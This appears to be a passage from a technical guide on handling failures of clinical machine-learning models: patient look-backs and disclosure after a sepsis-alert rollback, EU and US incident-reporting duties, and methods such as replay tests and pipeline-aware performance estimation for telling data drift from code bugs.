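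**Missed alerts.** For each of the 13 sepsis patients in the first row, the reviewer notes when signs of infection appeared, when a doctor first suspected sepsis, when antibiotics began, and when the working version would have raised the alert. If antibiotics began before the alert was due, the missing alert probably made no difference. If the alert was due at 2 p.m. and antibiotics began at 8 p.m., the fault delayed treatment by up to six hours, possibly less because a nurse might have dismissed the alert.

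The other 37 patients in that row have no sepsis diagnosis, and most of them avoided a false alarm. A few may have gone home with an infection that nobody recognized, so the reviewer should check whether any of the 37 died or were readmitted in the following weeks.

**False alerts.** The reviewer instead searches for patients whose doctors started antibiotics soon after the alert and stopped them when tests came back negative. The reviewer then checks these patients for allergic reactions, kidney damage and later infection with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that can flourish after antibiotics.

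Two clinicians should judge each doubtful chart separately, at first without knowing how the patient fared, because knowing that a patient died makes any delay look worse. The analyst should also break the missed alerts down by age, sex and ethnicity. Joyce and colleagues urge hospitals to treat bias as a safety risk, citing earlier analyses in which models trained on skewed data underestimated risk in patients who were not white.

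A replay isn't possible if the raw inputs are gone, but the hospital can still review the charts of all 60 patients with confirmed sepsis. This review would find most of the treatment delays, though it would not show which ones the software caused.

### What to tell patients

Staff should attend to patients who may need care before working out what went wrong. If the first list includes someone who went home two days ago with a fever and no alert, a doctor should phone that person without waiting for the chart review to finish.

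If the review finds that a patient was harmed, the hospital should tell the patient. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors should disclose an error, explain the actual or potential harm, and give patients the information they need to decide about further care. The doctor can say plainly, "A computer program that helps us spot serious infections was not working properly, and your treatment started later than it should have." The patient should also hear what the hospital has done about it and whom to call. The hospital can explain what happened to the patient before it knows why the software failed, so it should not wait to find the cause.

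Delays without lasting harm are harder to judge. Telling these patients may worry them about something that made no difference to their health. But they can't ask about a tool they have never heard of, and if the news comes out later, the hospital will appear to have hidden it. A hospital could reasonably tell only the patients whose care was changed by the fault. In the example, this would include a patient whose antibiotics came six hours late, even after a full recovery, but not patients whose only missed alert would have been a false alarm.

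### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

Four sets of deadlines matter most. All of them run from the day the organization becomes aware of the event.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Manufacturer | Serious incidents, including those that might have led to serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
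| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Serious harm; for medical devices, only breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| US device reporting rule, 21 CFR Part 803 | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
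| US device reporting rule, 21 CFR Part 803 | Hospital | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |

In the EU, medical device law governs the reporting of patient harm from an AI medical device. Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires the manufacturer to report serious incidents, so a hospital's main task is to tell the manufacturer quickly. Serious incidents include events that might have led to serious harm, so three weeks of missed sepsis alerts could qualify even if every patient recovered.

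The AI Act adds a second, narrower reporting duty for the provider, the organization that develops a high-risk AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 73(10), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, limits reports about medical devices to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) narrows this further, to significant interference with such rights on a large scale. A sepsis alert that repeatedly missed patients from one ethnic group might meet that test, which is another reason to break down the look-back by group.

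Outside medicine, where no equivalent sector law applies, Article 73 covers death and serious damage to health, property or the environment. A system can cause this harm indirectly. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The provider has to ask whether the harm would probably have happened anyway, and the chart review answers the same question. The provider may submit an incomplete first report, so it does not have to finish its investigation within 15 days.

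**When the AI Act's duty begins.** In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most AI devices that need outside certification fall into the product category, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of official guidance.

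The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which kept the general date of August 2, 2026, so on a literal reading its incident-reporting duty already applies. Yet *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates for incident reporting as well.

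The later dates are probably right in practice. Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, and Article 73 has little to apply to until Article 6 takes effect. A provider that wants certainty should ask its national authority. Systems already on the market before the relevant date may stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly.

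In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of medical device law that would extend the 15-day deadline to 30 days for incidents that involve no death, serious decline in health or public health threat (Baker McKenzie, *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025). The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on December 3, 2026, and wants to remove requirements that duplicate those of the AI Act (caleaeuropeana.ro, *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). The reform is not yet law. Medical devices remain under the AI Act's ordinary product rules, because the Digital Omnibus removed only machinery from them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

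**In the United States,** a hospital's duties after a rollback depend on whether the tool is legally a medical device. Some clinical decision support software is, while many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority. Joyce and colleagues describe the oversight as fragmented, with several federal agencies involved and a growing number of state laws. A hospital should determine each tool's legal status before an incident and record it in the inventory of AI tools that Joyce and colleagues recommend.

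If the model is a medical device, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have contributed to. They can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but they should at least tell the manufacturer, which must report some malfunctions itself. A rollback that the manufacturer performs to reduce a risk to health may also count as a "correction" under 21 CFR Part 806. If it does, the manufacturer must report it to the FDA within 10 working days, unless it has already given the same information in an incident report.

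### Does a rollback break the rule against altering the system?

Article 73(6) of the AI Act requires a provider to investigate a serious incident without delay. If the investigation involves altering the system in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes, the provider must first inform the competent authorities. Article 89 of the Medical Device Regulation places almost the same requirement on manufacturers, and it is the rule that matters now for a hospital's sepsis alert.

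An automatic rollback seems to be such an alteration, and it happens before anybody could inform an authority. There are still good reasons to think it is lawful. The limit applies to investigations, and a rollback is a safety measure. The paragraph also covers what happens after the provider reports an incident, but the rollback usually comes first. Finally, Article 20 of the AI Act, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 20*, will require providers to immediately correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules, and it would be odd if another article prohibited them from doing so.

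The European Commission's draft defines alteration more broadly, to include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, changes that make data unavailable, and changes to logs that prevent anyone from reconstructing events. Any change that could harm the authorities' assessment would require notice. The law firm Freshfields also reads the draft as directed at changes that make later analysis unreliable. On that reading, a rollback that redirects traffic and leaves the withdrawn version intact causes little difficulty, but one that overwrites the model file and wipes the logs could cause the provider serious problems, whatever its purpose. The draft is not binding and does not discuss automatic rollbacks.

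What engineers do after the rollback carries the greater legal risk. Editing the live code to see whether the scores improve is risky because it alters the system under investigation. Engineers can avoid this risk by replaying inputs on a separate copy. If the live system needs an urgent repair, the provider must inform the authorities first but does not have to wait for their approval, so work can begin once it has sent a short message. The first report should state when the rollback happened, what triggered it, which versions were involved, and what evidence was lost.

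These duties fall mainly on the provider or manufacturer, but a hospital can become responsible for them. Under the draft guidance, a hospital that identifies a serious incident should inform the provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, its obligations pass to the hospital. A hospital that puts its own model into service may be the provider from the start.

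### Conditions for switching the model back on

The governance board should write down the conditions before anyone has tested a repair and has a result to defend. For the lactate bug, the first condition would be that engineers can reproduce the failure. The stored inputs should give the wrong scores with the bug present and the right ones without it. If the scores stay wrong after the repair, there is another fault.

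The second condition is evidence that the repaired model performs well, which is slow to gather from new patients. After a week of silent running with 20 sepsis cases, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. After four weeks, the margin is still about 9 points. If the cause was a code bug, the hospital can replay six months of stored records, which would supply about 520 cases in an afternoon and reduce the margin to between 3 and 4 points. If patients or treatment have changed, old records are a weaker guide, and the hospital has to wait for new cases.

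A shorter silent run is still worthwhile after a successful replay, because it tests the live feeds. Before the switch, the model owner should confirm that the threshold is stored with the model, that the trigger works, and that the fallback is ready to run again. Clinicians need to know the hour of the change, and somebody should be on call to monitor the model for the first few days.

Software should not decide on its own to restart retraining, because a run of clean inputs does not show that anyone has found the bug. In the design by Sadeghian and colleagues, such a run can be enough to restart it.

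If nobody finds a cause, the board has to weigh the risk of another failure against the daily harm from the fallback. If the fallback raises many more false alarms, as version 1 of Epic's sepsis model did, staff may begin to ignore it. It could then be safer to return the suspect version to use with a stricter trigger and a daily check of its inputs.

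## Why can monitoring alone not tell data drift from a code bug?

A chart of falling lactate looks the same whether the patients are less ill than last month or a failed job is filling in normal values, because the chart shows only recorded values. In their 2026 work on counterfactual testing, Leest and colleagues use *X* for a person's true state, *X\** for the recorded version and *Y* for the outcome. Data drift changes P(*X*, *Y*), the distribution of true states and outcomes together, and concept drift changes P(*Y* | *X*) in particular. A pipeline fault changes P(*X\** | *X*), the chance of recording a particular value for someone in a particular state.

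Software that monitors the inputs measures P(*X\**), which depends on both the people and the pipeline:

P(*X\**) = Σ P(*X\** | *X* = *x*) × P(*X* = *x*), summed over every true state *x*

A change in either factor on the right can produce the same value on the left. A more sensitive statistical test will detect the change sooner, but it can't show which factor changed without an added assumption or outside evidence.

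### One drop in activity, three explanations

Leest and colleagues use the example of a music-streaming company whose model predicts churn, or which subscribers won't renew. One input is listening activity, which the pipeline calculates by joining a table of listening events to a table of customers on their identifiers. One month, recorded activity falls. Customers may have lost interest, in which case more of them are about to leave. Or the identifiers may have stopped matching, and the code filled the gaps with zeros. In that case, the affected customers are listening as much as before and their risk of leaving hasn't changed.

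To see how much this matters, suppose the company has 1,000 customers and a crude model that predicts that everyone with zero recorded activity will leave and everyone else will stay. The table, which uses invented figures, adds a third explanation: a cheaper rival doubles the number of people who leave, but leavers and stayers each listen as much as those groups did before.

| What happened | Zero recorded activity | Of those, how many leave | Of the others, how many leave | All who leave | Wrong predictions |
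|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference month | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 (10%) | 200 | 160 |
| Some customers lose interest | 300 | 180 (60%) | 70 (10%) | 250 | 190 |
| A cheaper rival appears | 300 | 240 (80%) | 160 (23%) | 400 | 220 |
| The join fails for one customer in eight | 300 | 130 (43%) | 70 (10%) | 200 | 240 |

For each of the last three rows, monitoring software would report 300 customers with zero activity, even though the number of wrong predictions and the fix differ from row to row.

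Outcomes offer limited help in telling the two apart. After the join fails, the share of customers with zero recorded activity who leave falls from 60% to 43%. An analyst could reasonably take this for concept drift, but the share fell because the fault recorded 100 active customers as having no activity. Customers who really have stopped listening still leave at the old rate. The rival's arrival is true concept drift, and it also changes this share. The total number of leavers is a better clue, because a recording fault doesn't alter it unless the company acts on the wrong predictions. But in the public churn data that Leest and colleagues used, that total takes 37 days to arrive.

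Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Even with perfect knowledge of the old inputs and outcomes, and of the new inputs, nobody can work out an arbitrary model's new accuracy without assuming enough about the change to determine how inputs now relate to outcomes. In their example, two kinds of change, which correspond to the customers' loss of interest and the rival in the table, fit the same new inputs but give different error rates. So no method of estimating accuracy without new outcomes can work for every kind of change. Any product that promises such estimates relies on an assumption about the change, whether or not the vendor has stated it.

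### Hospital records can change while patients stay the same

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional healthcare provider whose electronic records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to public data, the true figure for adults in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many patients had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump suddenly without any change in the patients.

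Nothing is broken in this case, but the change would affect a model just as a pipeline fault would. Before the new form, a record with no vaccination could belong to almost anyone. Afterwards, it would mostly belong to people who really were unvaccinated, so the same recorded value would indicate a different level of risk.

Zhou and colleagues show that this apparent concept drift disappears if the record distinguishes missing values from true negatives, provided the gaps occur at random or depend only on features that are always recorded. The relation between the inputs, including the missing-value flags, and the outcome then stays the same, however often values go missing. Without the flags, a model can fail badly. In one of their examples, two columns hold the same measurement, but the old data nearly always lack the first and the new data nearly always lack the second. A linear model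 trained on the old data learns to rely on the second column, so on the new data it does no better than guessing the average outcome. In another example, it can do worse than guessing the average by an arbitrarily large factor.

Code that fills in a normal lactate value when the result is missing should also set a flag, which is easy to add, so that both the model and whoever investigates later can distinguish filled-in values from measured ones.

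Clinical researchers have begun to separate the two kinds of change. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, distinguishes population drift, such as a new mix of patients, from workflow-induced drift, in which data arrive late, stop arriving, or change meaning. It uses missing inputs and delays as indicators of workflow-induced drift. It treats the categories as a framework for analysis, not as mutually exclusive causes, which is sensible because a hospital that opens a new clinic often changes its forms in the same week.

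### What people who run these systems report

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants found it easy to detect shifts but hard to tell technical failures from harmless change. One said of the metrics, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down."

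Participants in six of the seven sessions described damaged or missing data as the main kind of internal failure. One team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that imported its source data. Another discovered after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Most teams relied on colleagues to explain a shift, such as an analyst who knew about a marketing campaign. In a hospital, that colleague might be a nurse who knows that the laboratory changed its analyzer. The sessions included no hospitals, and participants described their practice from memory, so the proportions may not apply to hospitals.

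*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. The most common complaint, in 31 sources, was the difficulty of isolating a root cause among connected components, followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills, in 30. Many tools detect drift, but telling real shifts from seasonal variation, batch effects and noise remains an open problem. Leest and colleagues point out that shift alarms show that something has changed but not why. They propose causal system maps, which are diagrams that trace how a change spreads through a system.

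### Two estimates, each built on an assumption

A team can try to estimate its model's performance while outcomes are unavailable. Two established methods show what happens when the assumed cause is wrong.

**Importance weighting** estimates the model's current errors from the reference data, where outcomes are known, by giving more weight to people who resemble the current population. In the invented example, the number of customers with zero activity has risen from 200 to 300, so each such customer from the reference month counts as 1.5 people. Each of the other 800 counts as 0.875. The model made 80 wrong predictions in each group, so the weighted total is 120 plus 70, or 190. This is correct if customers have lost interest. But the method also gives 190 if a rival has appeared, when the true number is 220, or if the join has failed, when it is 240.

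**Optimal transport** turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. Here, it pairs each current record with a similar one from the reference month and assigns it that customer's outcome. Of the 300 customers with zero recorded activity, 200 pair with customers who also had none. The other 100 have to pair with active customers, about 10 of whom left. This gives an estimate of 240 wrong predictions, which is correct for only one of the three explanations, the failed join.

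Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, developed this use of optimal transport with problems such as a dirty camera lens in mind. Dirt changes the image but not what the image shows, so they call such a shift label-preserving. They also prove that if the outcome probabilities of matched cases differ by at most ε, the estimate of average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is off by at most 2ε. On images they had deliberately degraded, the borrowed answers were right more than 85% of the time. A real loss of interest among customers badly violates the assumption that the shift is label-preserving, because the people behind the new zeros have become more likely to leave.

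Leest and colleagues measured the damage on the real churn data. They estimated a model's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

They imitated a change in behavior by sampling more of the less active users, and a failed join by setting the activity features to zero for a random half of the records. They then did both together. The table shows the mean absolute error of each estimate over 30 repetitions, where 0 is perfect.

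| What really changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when the change it assumes occurred, but under the other change it was less accurate than assuming no change. An error of 0.41 on a 0-to-1 scale makes an estimate useless. When both changes happened together, as they easily could in a hospital, the team would have done better to keep reporting the old F1 score.

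The 0.06 in the last row is probably partly due to luck. In the invented example, F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.65 when customers lose interest, because the model catches 72% of the leavers instead of 60%, and falls to 0.52 when the join fails, because precision drops from 60% to 43%. If the two changes also had opposite effects in the experiment, they would have partly cancelled out.

### Reproducing each change on old data

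The recorded features don't show how they were produced, so Leest and colleagues use information about the pipeline. Many data systems already log whether a join succeeded, when a stored value was last updated, and which version of the code ran. Their method uses these logs to reproduce the fault in reference data, where the outcomes are known. They define six kinds of fault. The sepsis examples below illustrate these faults but were not part of their tests.

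| Fault | Sepsis example | What the logs show | How to reproduce it on reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Nurses' temperature readings stop arriving | A missing-value flag | Blank the field at the same rate, then fill it in as the live code does |
| Failed join | Laboratory results don't match any patient | A flag for each failed match | Blank every feature from that table together |
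| Stale snapshot | Yesterday's medication list isn't refreshed | The age of the stored values | Substitute older stored values |
| Delayed events | Vital signs reach the model 20 minutes late | The delay at each prediction | Remove the most recent events and recalculate |
| Changed mapping | A test code now points to a different category | Source values beside the resulting features | Apply the new mapping to the old source values |
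| Workflow update | Half the wards use a new version of the feature code | The version used for each record | Assign versions in the same proportions and recalculate |

When engineers have the changed code, they can replay it directly on the old source values. For the last two faults, they can also work without the code. Leest and colleagues estimate the new relation from current pairs of source values and features, then apply it to the old source values.

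The second step adjusts for a change in the population by importance weighting, using only features that the fault does not affect. If the join for laboratory results is failing, an analyst could weight the reference patients by age and vital signs but not lactate. If the failures occur at random and the analyst can identify them from the logs, the analyst can also use lactate from the patients whose results matched.

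Finally, the current model runs on the altered reference data, and the analyst scores its predictions against the known outcomes, using the weights. This gives an estimate of how the model is performing today. Running the test again with one fault removed estimates the benefit of repairing it. If V stands for whatever measure of performance the team has chosen, then

repair gain = V(current population, one fault repaired) − V(current population, all current faults)

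Both terms keep the current population and every other fault unchanged, because a repair's benefit can depend on them. Restoring lactate results may help a great deal in an emergency department and very little on a ward where doctors rarely order the test.

The population step also assumes that, among people who are alike on the weighting features, the remaining features and the outcomes relate to one another as they did before. If doctors have begun to treat infections earlier, so that patients with the same vital signs now fare better, the weights can't account for that change. The method can therefore tell a pipeline fault from a change in the mix of patients, but it can still miss concept drift.

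### How well the combined method worked

The main experiments covered 15 public datasets. Three of them (the churn data, New York taxi trips, and loan defaults) had dates, so Leest and colleagues used earlier records as reference data and later ones as current data. The other 12 came from a benchmark called TableShift, which splits people into groups by a characteristic such as region or source of hospital admission. For these, the researchers changed the proportions of the groups between the reference and current data. The differences in population were real, but the researchers added the faults themselves.

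They compared the combined method with importance weighting, optimal transport, an assumption of no change, and two reduced versions, one that reproduced only the population change and one that reproduced only the fault. The table gives selected average errors in hundredths, so 5 means an error of 0.05.

| Data, fault and measure | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Combined method |
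|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, missing data, F1 | 4.81 | 3.99 | 12.22 | 2.63 |
| Churn, missing data, F1 | 11.21 | 9.87 | 15.71 | 6.84 |
| Churn, stale data, F1 | 11.37 | 16.96 | 16.22 | 8.46 |
| Churn, stale data, AUROC | 14.51 | 6.43 | 16.20 | 6.55 |
| Loan default, missing data, accuracy | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.46 |
| Loan default, missing data, F1 | 2.90 | 3.45 | 4.22 | 3.39 |

The combined method had the lowest error in 27 of 30 comparisons. In 21 of them, optimal transport did worse than assuming no change, so a more sophisticated method is not necessarily more accurate.

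The combined method lost in three cases, each by less than 0.005. For F1 on loan defaults, assuming no change was better when data were missing, and reproducing the fault alone was better when a mapping or workflow had changed. For AUROC on churn with stale data, ordinary importance weighting was better.

The size of the remaining errors matters more for a hospital. With missing data, the combined method's F1 estimates on the churn data were off by about 0.07 on average, so a true score of 0.60 could easily appear as 0.53. Such estimates are good enough to prompt an investigation, but too imprecise to determine on their own whether a model has fallen below a safety floor.

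Estimates of repair gain were generally more accurate. Accounting for the current population reduced the average error in every comparison. On the churn data with missing values, for example, assuming the repair would achieve nothing gave an error of 0.032 in the estimated F1 gain, testing it on the old population gave 0.024, and the combined method gave 0.016.

### A large fault may be barely worth repairing

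Leest and colleagues also followed one churn model through 12 simulated weeks, during which five faults came and went alongside real changes in customers. In week 6, the join to the customer profiles was failing for a substantial share of records. A dashboard would rank that failure near the top, but repairing it would have improved F1 very little. Correcting a changed mapping of payment methods offered the largest gain, both estimated and actual. The number of damaged records measures how much the data have changed, but not how much the model relied on those records.

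In week 9, the most valuable repair was correcting the units in which a workflow update had recorded amounts of money. The combined method ranked this repair first but underestimated its benefit. When tested on the old population, the same repair appeared to make the model slightly worse.

In week 12, correcting an out-of-date record of listening activity would have lowered F1, because sensitivity would have fallen by more than precision rose. Correct data can make a model worse by one measure, particularly while other faults remain. A hospital that repairs a feed should check sensitivity afterwards rather than assume it has improved.

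Because repair gain is an average, a fault that hardly affects overall F1 could still remove every warning for a small group, such as patients on dialysis. In medicine, analysts should therefore calculate the gain separately for such groups. The broken feed may also supply other tools, so a fault with a low repair gain should stay on the repair list even if other faults are fixed first.

The method also failed to detect the worst drop, in week 8, when the model's performance fell sharply and the churn rate nearly doubled from the week before. The drop occurred even without the added faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause. Either the customers or the data collection had changed in a way that neither the logs nor the weighting features reflected. A team that relied on the estimate would have left the model running until the outcomes came in five weeks later.

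### The diagnosis still has to come from somewhere

In the main experiments, the method received a correct description of every fault. In one further test, Leest and colleagues introduced four faults at once and described only some of them to the method. Errors fell as more faults were identified, and with even one identified, the combined method estimated current performance better than importance weighting did for every dataset and measure. This is encouraging for hospitals with incomplete logs, but the test never supplied a wrong diagnosis, such as blaming a failed join when the patients had really changed. An investigator under pressure could easily make that mistake.

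The pipelines also had few steps between the source data and the features, and all the data were in tables, so the results may not extend to scans or to a hospital's connected systems. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real incident, and this lack of live testing is common in the field. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported an evaluation in live use.

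Logs also miss some faults, because they cover only the steps that somebody thought to record. If a laboratory analyzer starts to read lactate a fifth too low, its results still arrive complete, on time and matched to the right patients. None of the flags in the table of faults would change, and the patients would appear less ill.

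## Which tests tell data drift from a code bug?

An analyzer that reads low without any warning in the logs is hard to diagnose, but most investigations can start with facts that somebody in the hospital already has. It is reasonable to suspect ordinary software first. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had nothing specifically to do with machine learning. The outages more often involved running one job across many computers. But the study counted outages, and a slow loss of accuracy may never cause one, so the share of rollbacks due to bugs is probably lower.

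### Cheap clues and their exceptions

Bugs tend to start more abruptly than drift, which tends to build up. Shankar and Parameswaran give the example of an engineer who switches to a better maps service that returns kilometres instead of miles. Every distance jumps by about 60% overnight.

But a bug can also cause damage slowly. At one company with a recommendation app, the job that refreshed user data failed for weeks, and the models kept using old values. Predictions were poor for new users, so the damage probably grew with each sign-up. The world can also change abruptly. Shankar and Parameswaran trained a model on New York taxi rides from January 2020 to predict large tips, and its accuracy began to drop in late March, as the pandemic spread.

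A rollback trigger can fire weeks after a problem starts. Daily figures that don't depend on patient outcomes, such as the share of patients with a lactate result, usually show when it started more precisely than the rollback date does.

Once the investigator has a date, they can look for a release or an upstream change just before it. A match is stronger evidence when such changes are rare. Suppose the systems that feed a sepsis model change twice a week on average, at random times. The chance that at least one change falls in the two days before any given moment is 1 − e^(−2 × 2/7), or about 44%, so a match is weak evidence. If the hospital releases a new version of the model itself only four times a year, the chance of a coincidental match is about 2%, so a match is much stronger evidence.

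If the system assigns patients to servers at random, a problem on only one server points strongly to software, because the patients can't explain the difference. A problem at one site is weaker evidence, since sites differ in their patients and equipment. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on stored images from five British screening services. It recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the older machine, though nobody had released a faulty version of the AI.

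Recovery after the rollback is one of the least reliable clues, though it is the most tempting. Performance may recover because the restored version doesn't use the broken feature, or because the trigger fired by chance. In the earlier example of a weekly check on 20 sepsis cases, a working model that fails through bad luck has a 97% chance of passing the following week, so a fallback of the same quality would usually appear to fix a fault that never existed. If performance doesn't recover, the investigator should compare the fallback with its own past record, because the older model may always have performed that badly.

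Comparing the model with people who judge the same cases can also help. Kelly and colleagues later ran the Google system silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023. In the first two weeks or so, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, both above target. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, and the human readers' results had shifted as well. Kelly and colleagues concluded that the data had changed since 2016, the year of the images they had used to set the threshold. A fault in the AI alone would not have affected the human readers, who couldn't see its output. Steady human results would have been less conclusive, because people can adapt to a change in the images that disrupts an AI's results.

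### The replay test

A replay can test the suspicion raised by these clues, because it changes the software and the data one at a time. The investigator takes raw inputs from before and after the problem began and runs each set through both the old and new software. "Software" here means the whole package, including the code that prepares the features, its libraries, the model file and the settings.

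The new software should first run on the new data, and its scores should match the ones that nurses received. If they don't, either the copy is incomplete or the live system has a fault, such as a server that times out while fetching laboratory results and continues without them. In both cases, the rest of the test has to wait.

The investigator then calculates the AUROC for all four combinations, using the same definition of sepsis and the same way of counting predictions. The table shows three invented results.

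| Pattern | Old software, old data | New software, old data | Old software, new data | New software, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mainly a bug | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| A bug exposed by new data | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the two versions perform the same, and both do worse on the new data. The release didn't cause the drop, so a rollback wouldn't have helped.

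In the second row, the new software does badly even on data from before its release, when the old software was working well. The new data accounts for only another 0.01 of the drop. Engineers can look for the bug using old records, which already have complete outcomes.

Ordinary testing before a release would miss the case in the third row. The new software works on the old data, and the old software works on the new data, but the new software fails on the new data. Suppose the new code accepts a lactate result only if its unit reads "mmol/L", while the old code ignored the unit. The laboratory then installs bedside devices that write "mmol/l". The failures would begin when the devices arrived, which would suggest that the laboratory caused them, but the simplest repair is in the code.

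That row has another possible explanation if the release included a retrained model. The new model may have learned less about a kind of patient who has since become common, in which case there is no bug. Running the new model file with the old feature code, and the old file with the new code, distinguishes the two explanations, as long as both versions use the same list of features.

Small samples make these numbers imprecise. With 60 sepsis cases, about three weeks' worth in the earlier example, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. Even with 520 cases from the earlier period, a fall from 0.80 to 0.72 is only just larger than chance could explain. Comparing two versions on the same 60 cases is much more precise, because a patient who is hard for one version to classify is usually hard for the other. If the two results have a correlation of 0.9, the margin on their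 difference is about 0.03. A replay can therefore confirm a bug as large as the one in the second row within weeks, when there may still be too few cases to confirm drift.

Using all the data since the problem began gives a fairer estimate of the loss than using only the weeks that set off the trigger. Those weeks are likely to be unusually bad, since that is why the trigger fired.

Engineers can do part of the test the same day, without patient outcomes. If a release was meant to leave the scores unchanged, they can run the old and new versions on yesterday's patients and list every score that differs. Each difference may point to a bug.

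Some rollbacks happen when there has been no release. The old and new software are then identical, and a replay can only confirm that. Reviewers still have to decide whether the patients changed or something upstream did.

### When the inputs are missing or already wrong

A replay on prepared features can give the wrong answer. Suppose the hospital kept only the features, and the bug in the second row is in the code that prepares them. The features stored since the release contain the error, so the old and new models both score about 0.70 on them. Both score 0.80 on the earlier, correct features, so the drop looks like drift. The hospital might then retrain a good model on damaged data.

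Raw inputs are bulkier, and Shankar and Parameswaran report that logging them for every component quickly gets expensive. Shankar worked at a start-up that had to purge its logs every few months. The two researchers suggest keeping a random sample. For a rare condition, it would be better to keep every confirmed case and sample only the other patients. With all 60 sepsis patients and a random tenth of the rest, the margin of error on the AUROC would rise only from 0.068 to 0.072. A hospital could thin the records only after the diagnoses were complete and the look-back was over.

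Even with complete raw inputs, a replay can't detect values that were wrong on arrival. If a laboratory analyzer reads a fifth too low, both versions of the software receive the same low values, and the replay shows the drift pattern. It shows the same pattern when both versions share a fault, such as Mayo Clinic's missing link to the new troponin code. A result in the first row of the table therefore rules out the new release as the cause, but it doesn't prove that the patients have changed.

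Mammography machines sharpen and adjust each image before a person or an AI reads it. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) notes that breast screening services rarely keep the unprocessed data for long, so a replay has to start from images the machine has already altered.

The machine upgrade mentioned earlier, which tripled the AI's recall rate, was this kind of change. Mackenzie and colleagues report that the difference in sharpness was hardly visible to the human eye. Replaying the stored images through any version of the AI would have reproduced the extra recalls without showing what caused them.

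Each image file has a header that records the machine's software version. Mackenzie and colleagues collected these headers from 498 British systems of seven models and found two to seven software versions in use for each model. At one department that tested 26 machines from a single manufacturer over 14 years, two to six versions were in use at any one time. Because versions overlap, an investigator can compare women screened in the same month on different versions. If recalls rose only on the upgraded machines, a nationwide change in the women screened is an unlikely explanation. The work is fiddly because each manufacturer stores the processing settings in a different part of the header.

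The AI could still find cancers after the upgrade. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* that, with a separate threshold for each software version, the AI would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers were found at screening.

An even better test is to measure something that can't have changed. British services routinely image a phantom, a test object with breast-like structures inside, for quality control. One Fujifilm machine imaged the same phantom before and after an update to its image processing, with similar exposure settings, and the later image had visibly higher contrast. Since the phantom was the same, the difference must have come from the machine. Mackenzie and colleagues caution that the processing may treat real breast tissue differently, so phantom images can reveal a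 change but can't measure its effect on patients.

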